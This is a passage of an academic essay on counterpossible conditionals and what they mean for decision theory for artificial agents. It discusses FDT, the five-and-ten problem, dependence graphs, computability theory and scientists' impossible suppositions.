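Nolan notes that people judge which similarities are relevant almost without effort, while philosophers struggle to say how they do it. A program could acquire some of this skill by training, and Kocurek proposes that agents learn which orderings work best in typical scenarios. He adds that arguably no single ordering works in every case, and that researchers should tailor orderings to particular applications. An agent in an unfamiliar environment would then have to choose an ordering itself. To compare two orderings by their results, it would have to work out what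 would happen if it used each one, even though it is deterministic and will use only one.

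## Dependence graphs over mathematical facts

A similarity ranking doesn't tell an agent which facts depend on its choice. A graph like the one in FDT's formula states this directly, because its arrows run from each fact, physical or mathematical, to the facts that depend on it. For the five-and-ten problem, the graph might look like this:

```
A's code  →  A()  →  U()  ←  U's payout rule
```

If the agent sets A() to 10, it recalculates U() from the payout rule and gets 10. The code of A is upstream of A(), so it doesn't change.

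### Cutting the incoming links

A's code makes A() equal to 5, which conflicts with the new value, so the agent drops the link between the code and the value of A(). Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same step in CDT's graph, where setting the action cuts its correlation with the predisposition behind it.

*Grounding Entails Counterpossible Non-Triviality* (Wilson 2016) illustrates the step with a barometer. A low reading is good evidence of low pressure, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the pressure in the room. So "if the needle pointed to low" can mean two things, and to work out what moving the needle would do, we have to suppose that the link from the pressure to the needle is cut.

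The same cut blocks the spurious proof. PA could prove "if A() = 10, then U() = 0" only because A's code makes A() = 10 false. Once the agent has dropped the link from the code to the output, it can no longer show that A() isn't 10. The cut also helps the agent that would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so always goes left. The state of the circuits is upstream of the choice, so supposing that the agent goes right doesn't change it.

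### Grounding

Wilson uses these graphs to study grounding, the relation between a fact and whatever it holds in virtue of. A set, for example, exists in virtue of its members. The set whose only member is Socrates exists at every possible world where Socrates exists and at no others, so comparing possible worlds can't show which depends on which. Wilson draws an arrow from Socrates to the set and reads off these conditionals:

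- If an intervention had prevented Socrates from existing, the set would not have existed.
- If an intervention had prevented the set from existing, Socrates would still have existed.

Both are true in Wilson's model, and both become false if we negate their consequents. The second is a counterpossible, because no possible world contains Socrates without the set. Wilson evaluates both the same way, by changing one node, cutting its incoming arrows and following the remaining arrows forwards.

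The set doesn't exist in possible worlds without Socrates. Nolan's condition, which puts every possible world closer than any impossible one, would have us consider those worlds. Wilson's intervention excludes them because it has to remove the set without removing Socrates. Similarly, an agent that sets A() to 10 keeps its code and changes only what the code returns, so it doesn't have to decide which other code it would have had.

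Jonathan Schaffer also modelled grounding on causation in 2016, using the same kind of equations for both. He regards grounding and causation as two species of a more general relation, whereas Wilson (2018), in *Metaphysical Causation*, holds that grounding is a kind of causation that laws of nature do not mediate. An agent's graph would be the same on either view.

### Giving 13 new factors

In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017) apply the approach to arithmetic. Their main example is North American cicadas with life cycles of 13 or 17 years. One explanation is that prime-numbered cycles help them avoid predators that also appear periodically. Ecological constraints keep the cicadas' cycle between 12 and 18 years. A 14-year cicada could meet predators with cycles of 1, 2, 7 or 14 years every time it emerged, but a 13-year cicada could meet only those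 with cycles of 1 or 13 years every time. So it seems that if 13 had the factors 2 and 6, the 13-year cicadas wouldn't have 13-year cycles.

Baron and colleagues evaluate this conditional by holding some facts fixed, changing the fact in the "if" part, and following the consequences through everything else. If they held all of arithmetic fixed, 2 × 6 would be both 12 and 13. They compare this mistake to arguing that if John had worn a blue jacket instead of his green one, blue would be green. They advise holding fewer facts fixed and trying again, stopping at the largest collection that produces no contradiction. Here they replace multiplication with a function, multiplication*, that gives 13 for 2 and 6 and otherwise agrees with multiplication.

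They then hold fixed the link between the numbers and the cicadas' years. An interval of 13 years now divides into six two-year periods, so 13-year cicadas would meet two-year predators and the conditional is true. Other conditionals of this kind are false. If 12 had the additional factors 5 and 7, a 12-year cycle would be even worse, but the 13-year cicadas would be unaffected. If 13 had the factors 19 and 23, the added risk to the cicadas would come from predators with cycles of 19 or 23 years, which the ecological constraints rule out.

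Numbers also describe gravity. If the change to arithmetic made the inverse-square law behave like an inverse-cube law, galaxies wouldn't form and there would be no cicadas. Baron and colleagues therefore let every link between numbers and the physical world break except the one to the cicadas' life cycles. Letting the other links break is also a reply to MacAskill's worry that an agent supposing different arithmetic would have to imagine a world without electrons.

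Baron and colleagues draw the example as a graph too. One node represents the claim that 13 and 17 share no factors with 2 or 3, and arrows lead to it from the nodes for "13 is prime" and "17 is prime". Setting it to false breaks those arrows, so 13 is still prime in the model, but the cicadas' life cycles change. This node works exactly like the node for a two-year predator. *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics* (Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, 2020) extends the method to cases where one mathematical fact explains another. An agent needs this extension when both A() and U() are mathematical facts.

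The verdict on the cicadas is open to doubt because replacing multiplication with multiplication* doesn't change addition. A two-year predator that appears in year 2 comes back in years 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, and repeatedly adding 2 still skips 13. If the link between numbers and years covers addition, the 13-year cicadas still avoid the predator and the conditional is false. Baron and colleagues can reply that we need to remove only the contradictions that matter to the conditional, and that when there are several largest collections of facts to hold fixed, we should pick the one that interests us. But here the truth of the conditional depends on which one we pick. *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* objects that the change alters the structure of the numbers, so the conditional is no longer about the natural numbers.

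Baron and colleagues assume that the conditional is true and look for a procedure that gives this verdict. They say that they "pass the buck" on why we should hold the cicada link fixed. That is reasonable in a theory of explanation, where the biologists already know how long the cicadas live. An agent has no such verdict to work back from, because it wants the conditional to find out what an action would lead to.

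### Where the arrows come from

Wilson says that an appropriate model is one that correctly captures the structure of the case, and that interventionists, the philosophers who analyse causation this way, have no independent test of appropriateness. We can at least test causal arrows by experiment, for example by moving a barometer's needle many times to see whether the pressure changes, then changing the pressure to see whether the needle moves.

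Nobody can do this with the value of 6288 + 1048, which is 7336 on every trial. We can tamper with one of the two calculators that compute the sum, but the other will still display 7336, so the experiment shows only that neither display affects the other. The arrows that matter to FDT run from the sum to both displays, and testing them would mean changing the sum. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no comparable method exists for such arrows. Andersen makes a related complaint in *Running Causation Aground*, arguing that the features that make causal models so attractive end up "distorted beyond use" when philosophers force them to fit grounding.

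If two calculators with no shared history always agree, they are probably computing the same thing, and a modeller can add a node for it. But their agreement doesn't show which way the arrows should point. Wilson discusses the mass, volume and density of a uniform body, where any two fix the third and it seems arbitrary to call one of them derivative. The same is true of 6288, 1048 and 7336, since subtracting either of the smaller numbers from 7336 gives the other. We could draw the arrows to match the steps of a program that adds the two smaller numbers, but another program might check the same equation by subtracting.

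Sam Eisenstat, who came up with the consistency example, suggested in an online discussion that the counterpart of CDT for logical statements would be a causal graph over those statements, in which each node has a full table of what would hold under different settings of the others. He thought that people use this kind of reasoning, together with choosing whole policies instead of single acts, in every thought experiment where they have an intuition about what to do. But he knew of no proposal that defined such a graph and worked on some easy examples.

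Eisenstat then mentioned a trivial exception, a graph that lists the logical statements in any order that puts the agent's decision first and has an arrow from each statement to every later one. He says this graph works wherever an agent can successfully choose by proving what follows from each action. It gets his consistency example wrong because it treats everything that provably follows from the action as a result of the action.

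The graph fails because no links point to the decision. With no links to cut, setting the decision has the same effect on every other belief as learning what it is. Similarly, a weather graph that put the barometer first would imply that moving the needle changes the pressure. To do better, the modeller has to put some statements before the decision, but the construction doesn't determine which.

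### Two programs for one function

Suppose one program adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, and another calculates 100 × 101 and halves the result. Both print 5050. A modeller could draw either of these graphs:

```
Graph 1: one node for the sum

                  sum of 1 to 100
                   /           \
                  v             v
       program 1 prints     program 2 prints

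Graph 2: separate nodes for the calculations

  running total after 60          100 × 101
             |                        |
             v                        v
     program 1 prints         program 2 prints
```

Now suppose that program 1 printed 5051. In the first graph, the modeller can set the sum to 5051, and program 2 prints 5051 too. In the second, the modeller can change the running total after 60 numbers from 1830 to 1831. Program 1 then prints 5051 and program 2 still prints 5050. Both graphs fit everything the programs actually do. FDT's definition of subjunctive dependence favours the first, because it links any two systems that compute the same function, whatever their method. (Kocurek notes that we might want a finer notion of algorithm, on which several algorithms can have the same inputs and outputs, but he sets the complication aside.)

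The choice of graph matters when the programs play each other. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates if its graph links its opponent's move to its own, and defects if the graph holds that move fixed.

The modeller could make the shared node stand for a method, a whole function, or only the answer to the present problem. If it stands only for the answer, the graph links the agent to any program that gives the same answer here. If the agent cooperates, that includes a program whose entire code is "return cooperate". The table shows what the agent does against three opponents.

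| Opponent | Shared node is the method | Shared node is the function | Shared node is this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answers to every problem, by another method | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| The same, except on one problem that never comes up | defect | defect | cooperate |
| The one-line program | defect | defect | cooperate |

A defender of FDT would want the agent to cooperate with the first two opponents and defect against the third, where defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2. None of the columns gives this result. A modeller can get it by judging case by case which differences between programs matter, but the graph was supposed to determine which ones matter.

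Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might learn which graphs work best, and payoffs provide some guidance. If both copies of a program use a graph that links them, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 1. But this comparison changes both copies' graphs at once. If the trainer changes one copy at a time, a copy that drops the link while the other keeps cooperating gets 3, so training favours graphs without the link. The trainer therefore has to decide whether the copies change together before the agent can learn whether they do.

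## Counterpossibles about what is computable

One family of counterpossibles describes what algorithms could do if some unsolvable problem were solvable. Mathematicians have proved theorems that show which of these conditionals are true, so nobody has to decide first which facts depend on which, as they would to use a similarity ranking or a dependence graph. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, uses them to argue against the vacuity thesis. They are the best evidence that conditionals with impossible antecedents can have definite truth values, and it would help the five-and-ten agent if "if A() were 10, U would pay 10" got its truth value in the same way.

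### Problems that no algorithm solves

An algorithm decides a problem if it stops with the right yes-or-no answer for every instance. For example, truth tables decide whether a formula built with "and", "or" and "not" is true whatever the truth values of its parts. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm decides them.

No program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose a program H solved it. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. If the program would stop, D runs forever, and otherwise D stops. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so H can't exist.

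Two more undecidable problems matter for Jenny's argument. The validity problem is to tell which sentences of predicate logic, the logic of "all" and "some", are true under every interpretation. The problem of arithmetical truth is to tell which sentences about adding and multiplying whole numbers are true.

Some undecidable problems are harder than others. To compare them, Alan Turing imagined an oracle machine, a computer with a black box that answers every instance of some problem, even an undecidable one. Jenny compares the box to a storage device plugged into a spare port. A problem Q is Turing reducible to a problem P if an oracle machine with a box for P could decide Q.

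The halting problem is Turing reducible to the validity problem. Given a program and an input, we can express in a sentence of predicate logic that if a machine starts in the program's initial state with that input and follows the program's rules, it reaches a stopping state. The sentence is valid exactly if the program stops on that input, so we can find out whether it stops by asking one question of a box that decides validity.

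Arithmetical truth is not Turing reducible to the validity problem. The argument about D also applies to machines with a box for validity, so no such machine can decide which of these machines stop. For each of them, a sentence of arithmetic can state that it stops. If a box for validity were enough to decide arithmetical truth, it would therefore also be enough to decide which of these machines stop, which the argument rules out.

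These two results stand behind Jenny's pair of conditionals:

- If the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable too. This is true.
- If the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would be decidable too. This is false.

The vacuity thesis makes both conditionals true. A theory on which every counterpossible is false would be no better, since it would wrongly make the first one false.

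Jenny has to show that the "if" part is impossible. The theorems show only that no Turing machine, Turing's mathematical model of a computer, decides the validity problem. To conclude that no algorithm does, we need the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that Turing machines can decide whatever any algorithm can. Jenny argues that this thesis could not have been false. The limits that Turing and Alonzo Church discovered in 1936 don't come from poor technology or the laws of nature. Algorithms are abstract objects, like numbers, so if there is no algorithm for a problem, there couldn't have been one, though a god might know which sentences are valid in some other way.

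Timothy Chow questioned this argument in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory* (2016), a discussion on a mailing list for logicians. He said that he could judge the second conditional only by imagining a possible world where validity is decidable. If there is no such world, he isn't sure what the conditional means, and he suspects that people call it false because they secretly take its "if" part to be possible. Jenny replied that Chow may have been imagining an impossible world. Jenny would also accept the weaker conclusion that the vacuity thesis holds only if we count such worlds among those that make a supposition non-vacuous.

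### Worlds where more is decidable

Jenny's semantics still evaluates conditionals at the closest worlds but takes both the worlds and their ordering from computability theory. Two problems have the same Turing degree if each is Turing reducible to the other. A world is an "ideal", which is a collection of Turing degrees such that if it contains a degree, it also contains every degree reducible to it, and if it contains the degrees of two problems, it also contains the degree of the two combined. At that world, algorithms can decide exactly the problems whose degrees are in the ideal.

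At the lowest world, which stands for the actual one, only the computable problems are decidable. One world is closer to it than another if everything decidable at the first is also decidable at the second, but not the reverse. At the closest world where validity is decidable, the decidable problems are therefore exactly those Turing reducible to validity. These include the halting problem but not arithmetical truth, so the two conditionals get the right truth values. In general, "if P were decidable, Q would be" is true at the lowest world exactly when Q is Turing reducible to P.

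Some worlds are not comparable in closeness, because for some problems P and Q, neither is reducible to the other. Lewis's theory doesn't allow this, since it requires any two worlds to be equally close or one to be closer than the other, so Jenny needs a slightly weaker logic of conditionals. He keeps part of the vacuity thesis. Validity is not both decidable and undecidable at any world on his list, so any conditional with that contradiction as its antecedent is true.

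This ordering is far better defined than any ranking of worlds where A() is 10, but it works because Jenny built reducibility into the worlds. If a world could add only the validity problem to the decidable problems, that world would be the closest, and both conditionals would be false. Jenny's first condition on worlds rules out such a world. He accepts that, on one understanding of his model, the worlds are only a tool, constructed from a relation we already express with conditionals. The truth values then come from the theorems, and the worlds organise them.

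### Are the conditionals only shorthand?

Defenders of the vacuity thesis can reply that these conditionals loosely restate undisputed claims about reducibility. Jenny answers by citing textbooks such as Martin Davis's *Computability and Unsolvability* (1958), which introduces the subject with the question "If we could solve P, what else could we solve?" Jenny holds that such conditionals express what reducibility means. If so, the vacuity thesis would make every undecidable problem reducible to every other, and the study of reducibility would become the study of which problems are decidable. He thinks philosophers should give up a theory of conditionals rather than deprive an established part of mathematics of its subject, an attitude he calls "philosophical humility".

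He then considers other ways of reading the conditionals. They aren't idioms, because idioms like "keep an eye out" resist changes to their parts, while these conditionals combine normally with "not", "some" and "every". For instance, Gerald Sacks proved a theorem in 1964 about problems whose "yes" instances a program can list one by one. If Q and P are two such problems, and Q is reducible to P but not the reverse, some third problem lies strictly between them. In terms of conditionals, there is some problem that would be decidable if P were, Q would be decidable if that problem were, and neither conditional holds in reverse.

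Nor are they disguised material conditionals. A true material conditional stays true when we add something to its "if" part, but a true counterpossible can become false. If validity were decidable, arithmetical truth still wouldn't be, but if validity and arithmetical truth were both decidable, arithmetical truth would be.

Another reading replaces the impossible algorithm with a strange but possible machine. Such a machine might be a computer that takes a minute for its first step, half a minute for the second, and so on, so that it finishes infinitely many steps in two minutes. It could settle whether a sentence is valid by listing all the valid ones. But it could also settle pairs of problems where neither is reducible to the other. For such a pair, this reading makes "If the first problem were computable, the second would be too" true when it should be false.

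On the best alternative reading, the first conditional says that some algorithm could decide the halting problem if we gave it complete information about which sentences are valid. This reading mentions no impossible algorithm, and Jenny agrees that it gives the right results about which problems reduce to which. But he objects that people understand reducibility before they understand algorithms that receive such information. He cites Hartley Rogers's 1967 textbook, which explains reducibility in terms of what we could calculate given a method for calculating something else. Rogers then rejects one technical definition because it leaves out some intuitive cases, and prefers Turing's because it includes them. Jenny argues that Rogers could not have compared the definitions this way without an earlier notion of reducibility to test them against.

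Dohrn, in *The Counterpossibles of Science Versus the Science of Counterpossibles*, thinks our intuitions can sort these cases correctly even if both conditionals are strictly true. We accept "if validity were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable" because there is an argument from the premise to the conclusion that works whether or not the premise is possible. We reject "if validity were decidable, arithmetical truth would be decidable" because there is no such argument. Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne, whom Dohrn quotes, add that none of Jenny's examples of conditionals that mathematicians deny come from the writing of actual mathematicians.

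Dohrn's objection weakens the case against the vacuity thesis. Rogers needed some earlier notion of reducibility, but "there is a way of turning answers to P into answers to Q" would have served, and it supposes nothing impossible. For an agent the dispute matters less. It needs one definite answer for each option, and the theorems supply that whether the conditionals are literally true or are shorthand. (Philosophers have made similar claims for counterpossibles in physics and biology, with less mathematics to settle them.)

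### Why a program's output is different

Jenny and his critics don't discuss agents, so the argument that his account fails to transfer to agents is not theirs. It uses only standard facts about reducibility.

The output of any program that halts is computable. If A returns 5, for example, a program that just prints "no" decides whether A() is 10. Every computable problem is Turing reducible to every other, because an oracle machine can ignore its oracle and compute the answer directly. So "if A's output were computable, U's output would be computable" is true, and so is the same conditional for any other pair of computable problems. Turing reducibility distinguishes the halting problem from arithmetical truth, but it does not distinguish a payment of 10 from a payment of 0.

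Jenny's suppositions are also of a different kind from the agent's. His worlds differ in which questions algorithms can answer, but the right answers are the same at all of them. At every world, the same sentences of logic are valid and A() is 5. If we added the sentence "A() = 10" to his language with its usual meaning, it would be false at every world, so everything would follow from it, as on the vacuity thesis.

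Jenny stresses on the mailing list that his suppositions contradict no mathematics. When he supposes that validity is decidable, he is supposing that the Church–Turing thesis is false, not that a Turing machine decides validity, which would contradict a theorem. The logician John Burgess at first took him to be denying mathematical truths. Once he saw the difference, he agreed that decidable validity would not directly give decidable arithmetical truth, but he still doubted that the textbook authors meant what Jenny takes them to mean. Similarly, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2018) observe in *The Necessity of Mathematics* that people reasoning about Turing machines hold the truths of mathematics fixed but ignore the laws of physics, which may rule out an infinite tape.

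*Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen 2026) presents a logic in which impossible suppositions that leave classical logic intact lead to worlds where ordinary reasoning still works. Contradictory suppositions lead to worlds where each sentence has an arbitrary truth value. Jenny's suppositions belong to the first group. An agent's supposition that A() is 10 belongs to the second if the agent also holds fixed its own code and the axioms of arithmetic, because these contradict one another.

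### Reductions with limited resources

Computer scientists distinguish among computable problems by limiting the time a reduction may take. For example, they agree that if there were a fast algorithm for deciding whether some choice of truth values makes a formula true, there would be a fast one for deciding whether a salesman can visit a list of cities within a given distance, although most of them believe neither algorithm exists. But "fast" here describes how running time grows as instances get larger. A program without inputs has a single output, so there are no larger instances, and a one-line program that prints the output is as fast as possible.

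We could instead measure the length and running time of particular programs, and ask how much a box containing A's output would help someone calculate U's. If A returns 5, then U pays 5. Here are two programs that calculate U's payment correctly with the help of the box:

```
Program 1:  print the number in the box
Program 2:  print 5
```

Both programs are short and fast. If we put 10 in the box, the first prints 10 and the second still prints 5, which are two of the rival answers to what U would pay if A took the ten. A reduction has to work only when the box gives right answers, but the agent wants to know what happens when the box gives a wrong one. Limits on time or length don't help, because they distinguish programs only by how long they are or how long they take to reach the right answer.

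### Answering the calls to A

The reason to trust the first program on a wrong answer is that it works in the same way as U. This suggests using U's own code as the reduction. Treat A as an oracle inside U, and whenever U calls A, supply the action under consideration without running A. Write U[a] for what U returns when every call to A gets the answer a. The agent is then very simple:

```
U():  x = A()
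      if x = 10, return 10
      if x = 5,  return 5

A():  work out U[5] and U[10]
      return the action with the higher result
```

U[5] is 5 and U[10] is 10, so A returns 10. The agent never has to suppose anything impossible, because "U[5] = 5" is an ordinary truth about a program, which can be checked by running it, even though A never returns 5. The agent doesn't search for proofs, so it avoids the spurious ones that Löb's theorem makes possible. Replacing A inside U also prevents an endless loop in which A runs U and U runs A.

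In the graph for this problem, the device sets A() to a value and cuts the link from A's code. The agent doesn't need a modeller to draw the arrow from A() to U(), because it can find the call in U's code. The device also works in Newcomb's problem if a perfect predictor makes her prediction by calling A. The prediction and the choice then both take the supposed value, so taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma call A, their moves change together, so the agent cooperates.

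Now suppose that U calls B, a translation of A into another programming language, instead of A, and pays whatever B picks. U then has no call to A that could be answered with 5 or 10, so U[5] and U[10] are the same calculation. To carry it out, the agent has to run B. B does what A does, so it starts by running U, which runs B again, and so on without end. Suppose the programmer gives both programs a limit of t steps for evaluating each option, and counts an unfinished evaluation as worth nothing. The B inside A's evaluation would need t steps to give up on its first option, and by then A's own t steps have run out, so both options are counted as worth nothing. A similar loop arises if U calls A with two different inputs, as it would for the twins in a red room and a blue room.

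The agent could try to find every program that computes the same function as A and answer those calls too. No algorithm can do this in general, which we can prove by a reduction from the halting problem. Take any program P and input x. Write a program Q that takes a number n, runs P on x for n steps, and returns 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. P never stops on x if and only if Q computes the same function as a program that always returns 0. So if we could always tell whether two programs compute the same function, we could decide the halting problem.

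In easy cases, such as when one program is a plain translation of the other, the agent could prove that two programs agree. But when a program has only one output, proofs of agreement link it to too many others. If A returns 5, PA proves that A agrees with every program that returns 5, so the agent would again treat unrelated one-line programs as copies of itself. In the discussion of the LessWrong forum post *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals*, one participant says that recognising which structures implement a function is a deep problem, doesn't claim to have solved it, and points out that FDT already had it.

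The device can also fail when the environment contains no copy of A at all. Here is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor looks for a proof:

```
U():  if PA has a proof, at most N symbols long, that A() = "one box",
          put $1,000,000 in box B
      return the money in whatever A() picks
```

The agent can replace the call to A in the last line with the action it supposes. The first line only searches for a proof about A's code, so the search has the same result whichever action the agent supposes. If the search finds a proof, taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,001,000. If it doesn't, taking one box yields nothing and taking both yields $1,000. So the agent takes both boxes either way. Since PA proves no falsehoods about what programs return, there is no proof that A takes one box, so box B is empty and the agent gets $1,000. A program whose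 whole code is "take one box" would get $1,000,000, provided that N is large enough to allow a very short proof.

The agent could assume that the search succeeds whenever it supposes that it takes one box. But U might instead search for a proof of some other statement that is true only if A takes one box, such as that A doesn't take both boxes, or that A's output has six letters when written without the space. To handle all these searches correctly, the agent would need to know which mathematical statements would have different truth values if its output were different.

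## Whether scientists' counterpossibles are more than a heuristic

Jenny's conditionals belong to mathematics, but scientists also reason from impossible suppositions about water, rabbits and gases. Some philosophers think this practice refutes the vacuity thesis. Hicks (2022), in *Counterparts and Counterpossibles*, quotes an example from Peter Tan, who argued this in 2019: if water were a continuous, incompressible medium, it would behave as the Navier–Stokes equations describe. Real water consists of molecules, and many philosophers hold that nothing could be water without being H₂O, which would make the supposition impossible. Yet the conditional seems true, and Tan adds that the waves in real water are close to those that continuous water would have. If every counterpossible is true, it is also true that continuous water would behave like sand, and the comparison with real water is uninformative.

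Hicks makes a similar point about testing theories. To find out whether heat is a substance, scientists can ask how it would behave if it were one and check whether it behaves that way. Heat is the motion of molecules, so it presumably could not have been a substance. The vacuity thesis then implies that every claim about how heat would behave if it were a substance is true, so no observation could count against the substance theory.

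### Eighty-six biologists and some fractional rabbits

Dohrn accepts that philosophers should respect good scientific practice, but objects that philosophers wrote many of these conditionals themselves and then attributed them to scientists. McLoone, Grützner and Stuart (2023), in *Counterpossibles in science*, therefore put two such conditionals to biologists. They recruited people through universities and social media, and excluded one of the 87 who completed the survey for admitting to not taking it seriously. Half of the remaining 86 had a PhD in biology.

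The participants saw the logistic equation, a standard model of population growth:

```
dN/dt = r × N × (1 − N/K)
```

N is the size of the population, r is its growth rate, and K is the carrying capacity, the largest population that the habitat can support. The equation treats N as a quantity that varies smoothly, so it allows a population of 12.7 rabbits. McLoone and colleagues explained the difference between breaking a law of nature and being impossible in the strongest sense, and asked which of these, if either, applied to fractional rabbits. They then asked whether two conditionals were true:

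- If some rabbits satisfied the assumptions of the equation, their number would eventually equal K.
- If some rabbits satisfied the assumptions of the equation, they would eventually go extinct.

Of the 76 people who judged the conditional about K, 51 (67%) called it true. Of the 68 who judged the one about extinction, 54 (79%) called it false. Most of those who explained their answers appealed to the mathematics. One wrote, "Because that is what the equation predicts". Nobody called either conditional true on the ground that its "if" part was impossible.

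If people judged conditionals as the vacuity thesis says they should, those who thought fractional rabbits impossible would have called the extinction conditional true. McLoone and colleagues found no significant association between the two judgements, but the test is weak. Of the 69 people whose views on possibility they report, 35 thought fractional rabbits possible in the strongest sense, so for them the conditionals weren't counterpossibles. Only 29 thought them impossible in both senses, and a comparison of such small groups could easily miss a real difference. Every participant also saw the questions in the same order.

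Among participants with a PhD, 18 of 38 called the conditional about K false. McLoone and colleagues attribute many of these answers to a misunderstanding of the mathematics, because the biologists thought that the population would approach K without reaching it. But those biologists were right. A population that starts at half of K follows the curve N = K/(1 + e^(−rt)), where t is the time elapsed, and gets ever closer to K without equaling it. This mistake supports the main finding, because the equation determines the correct answer even when the researchers get it wrong.

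### Williamson's rule of thumb

Williamson accepts that people judge some counterpossibles false, and he explains why. To assess "if X were the case, Y would be the case", we suppose X, ask whether Y holds on that supposition, and give the conditional the same verdict. When we suppose that Hobbes squared the circle, we imagine him doing geometry in his room and see that sick children far away don't care. We therefore accept that they would not have cared and reject the claim that they would have. The impossibility of squaring the circle plays no part in this, and we could imagine Hobbes carrying out a possible construction in much the same way.

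Williamson argues that the rule is sometimes wrong, because mathematicians break it. In the proof that there is no largest prime, they conclude that if there were one, some number would be both prime and composite. On that supposition we still reject the contradiction as absurd, so by the rule we should reject the conditional too. But mathematicians accept the conditional, since it summarises their proof. If the rule fails for impossible suppositions, the verdicts we reach with it about Hobbes are poor evidence against the vacuity thesis.

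McLoone and colleagues reply that the rabbit case is different. We can judge the conditional about Hobbes without thinking about squaring the circle, but the equation can't describe the rabbits unless their number varies smoothly. The biologists also reached their verdicts by mathematical inference, so it is hard to see where the rule caused an error. McLoone and colleagues quote Williamson's own remark that such models are strictly impossible but that we can still distinguish what follows from the equations, what is inconsistent with them, and what is neither.

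Williamson can answer that the biologists were right about what follows from the equation, and were wrong only if they inferred that the extinction conditional is false. This reply leaves the biologists with everything they need for their work. The experiment then can't decide the issue, since both sides expect the same answers.

Counterpossibles can be useful even if the vacuity thesis is true. Williamson describes someone who wonders whether Plato was Socrates. A person he trusts tells him that if Plato had been Socrates, 2 + 2 would have been 5, so he can infer that Plato could not have been Socrates. But an agent that reasoned this way from "if A() were 10, 2 + 2 would be 5" could learn only that it won't take the ten dollars, not what U would pay if it did.

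### Pretending that a theory is possible

Wilson (2021), in *Counterpossible Reasoning in Physics*, considers the view that the laws of nature could not have been different. On this view, all conditionals about rival physical theories are counterpossibles, including the apparent truth that if spacetime were Newtonian, it would have Euclidean geometry. Wilson thinks someone who holds this view can say physicists pretend a theory is possible while they work out its consequences, just as a mathematics teacher does when she refutes a claim she already knows to be false. The pretence is useful because researchers often don't know whether a theory is possible, and don't need to know.

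A deliberating agent is in a similar position, since it doesn't yet know which of its options is impossible. It can pretend that each is possible and compare the results. But a physical theory supplies equations for working out what happens in the pretence, whereas "A() = 10" is a single sentence, so the agent still has to decide what else to include in it.

Wilson doesn't think pretence can account for claims about what depends on what. The Sun's presence causes the Earth to move in an ellipse, and to spell this out we suppose that an intervention removes the Sun, although that would violate the conservation of energy. The pressure of a gas depends on the momentum of its molecules. If, impossibly, something raised the pressure directly by amplifying the force of the molecules' impacts on the container, their average momentum would stay the same. If such conditionals were true only within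 a pretence, the dependence would be part of the pretence too. Wilson concludes that we must either accept something like impossible worlds or deny that physics describes this kind of dependence. Defenders of FDT face the same choice, because they want an agent to act on what really depends on its decision function.

### Conditionals about evidence

Vetter, in *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists*, agrees that some counterpossibles are true and others false, but argues that these are about what our evidence supports. Many ordinary counterfactuals are too. In an example she takes from Dorothy Edgington, the organiser of a treasure hunt says that the treasure is in the attic or the garden. A player sends her partner to the garden, searches the attic, and finds the treasure there. She explains that if it hadn't been in the attic, it would have been in the garden. This is sensible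 even if the organiser never considered hiding it in the garden.

Vetter's evidence is that swapping two names for the same thing, such as "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star", can change whether these counterpossibles are true. The choice of name shouldn't affect the truth of a conditional about the planet itself, but it can affect the truth of one about our evidence, because we may not know that both names refer to the same planet. Vetter concludes that counterpossibles about the things themselves are either all true or all false, depending on the details of the theory.

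Her reading would give the agent some nontrivial conditionals, but they would be dangerous to act on. She discusses a boy who has only silver coins in his pocket and hears a conjuror claim to have found a penny there. The boy replies that any coin of his would have been silver. He is right, but he can't turn pennies into silver by putting them in his pocket. In the smoking lesion case, the corresponding conditional is that if Fiona smoked, she would probably have the lesion. This is a reasonable claim about the evidence, yet FDT's defenders want Fiona to ignore it when she chooses.

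### Stand-ins for water

Hicks takes these conditionals to be about the things themselves, and he uses counterparts rather than impossible worlds. A counterpart is a thing in another possible world that resembles an actual thing closely enough to stand in for it. There could have been a continuous, incompressible fluid that floated boats, flowed in rivers and took the shape of its container. If water must be H₂O, that fluid would not have been water, but it can represent water when we ask what continuous water would do. The fluid obeys the Navier–Stokes equations because they follow from assumptions that include continuity and incompressibility, so Tan's conditional is true.

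Context determines which things count as counterparts. Hicks imagines someone at a school who says that if it were colder there, basketball would have been hockey. This could mean that hockey would have had basketball's place in the school's social life, or that the students who play basketball would have played hockey.

For an agent, a counterpart of its function δ might be a function that returns the ten but is otherwise similar. This is close to Leong's proposal to replace the original function with a similar one, and it leaves the same choices open, including whether the copy inside U changes too.

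Hicks says that his approach doesn't obviously extend to mathematical impossibilities, and he counts this in its favour. His treatment of a variant of Tan's example shows why an agent would have trouble using the approach. No possible fluid fits the supposition that water is a continuous, incompressible molecule made of hydrogen and oxygen, and he accepts that a conditional with that supposition is trivially true. An agent that supposes that A() is 10 and that A has its actual code faces the same problem.

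### What takes the place of the equation

The logistic equation and a starting population fix the number of rabbits at every later time. They are mathematically consistent and impossible only as a description of rabbits, which come in whole numbers. That fact isn't one of the equation's assumptions, so it can't produce a contradiction in the calculation. McLoone and colleagues build their semantics around this feature, adding impossible worlds where rabbits come in fractions but logic and mathematics still hold. They say that their approach gives no guidance on mathematically impossible suppositions, which include "A() = 10".

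In the five-and-ten problem, U's payout rule can serve as the equation. When the agent substitutes 5 or 10 for U's call to A, both calculations are consistent because the rule doesn't specify which number A returns.

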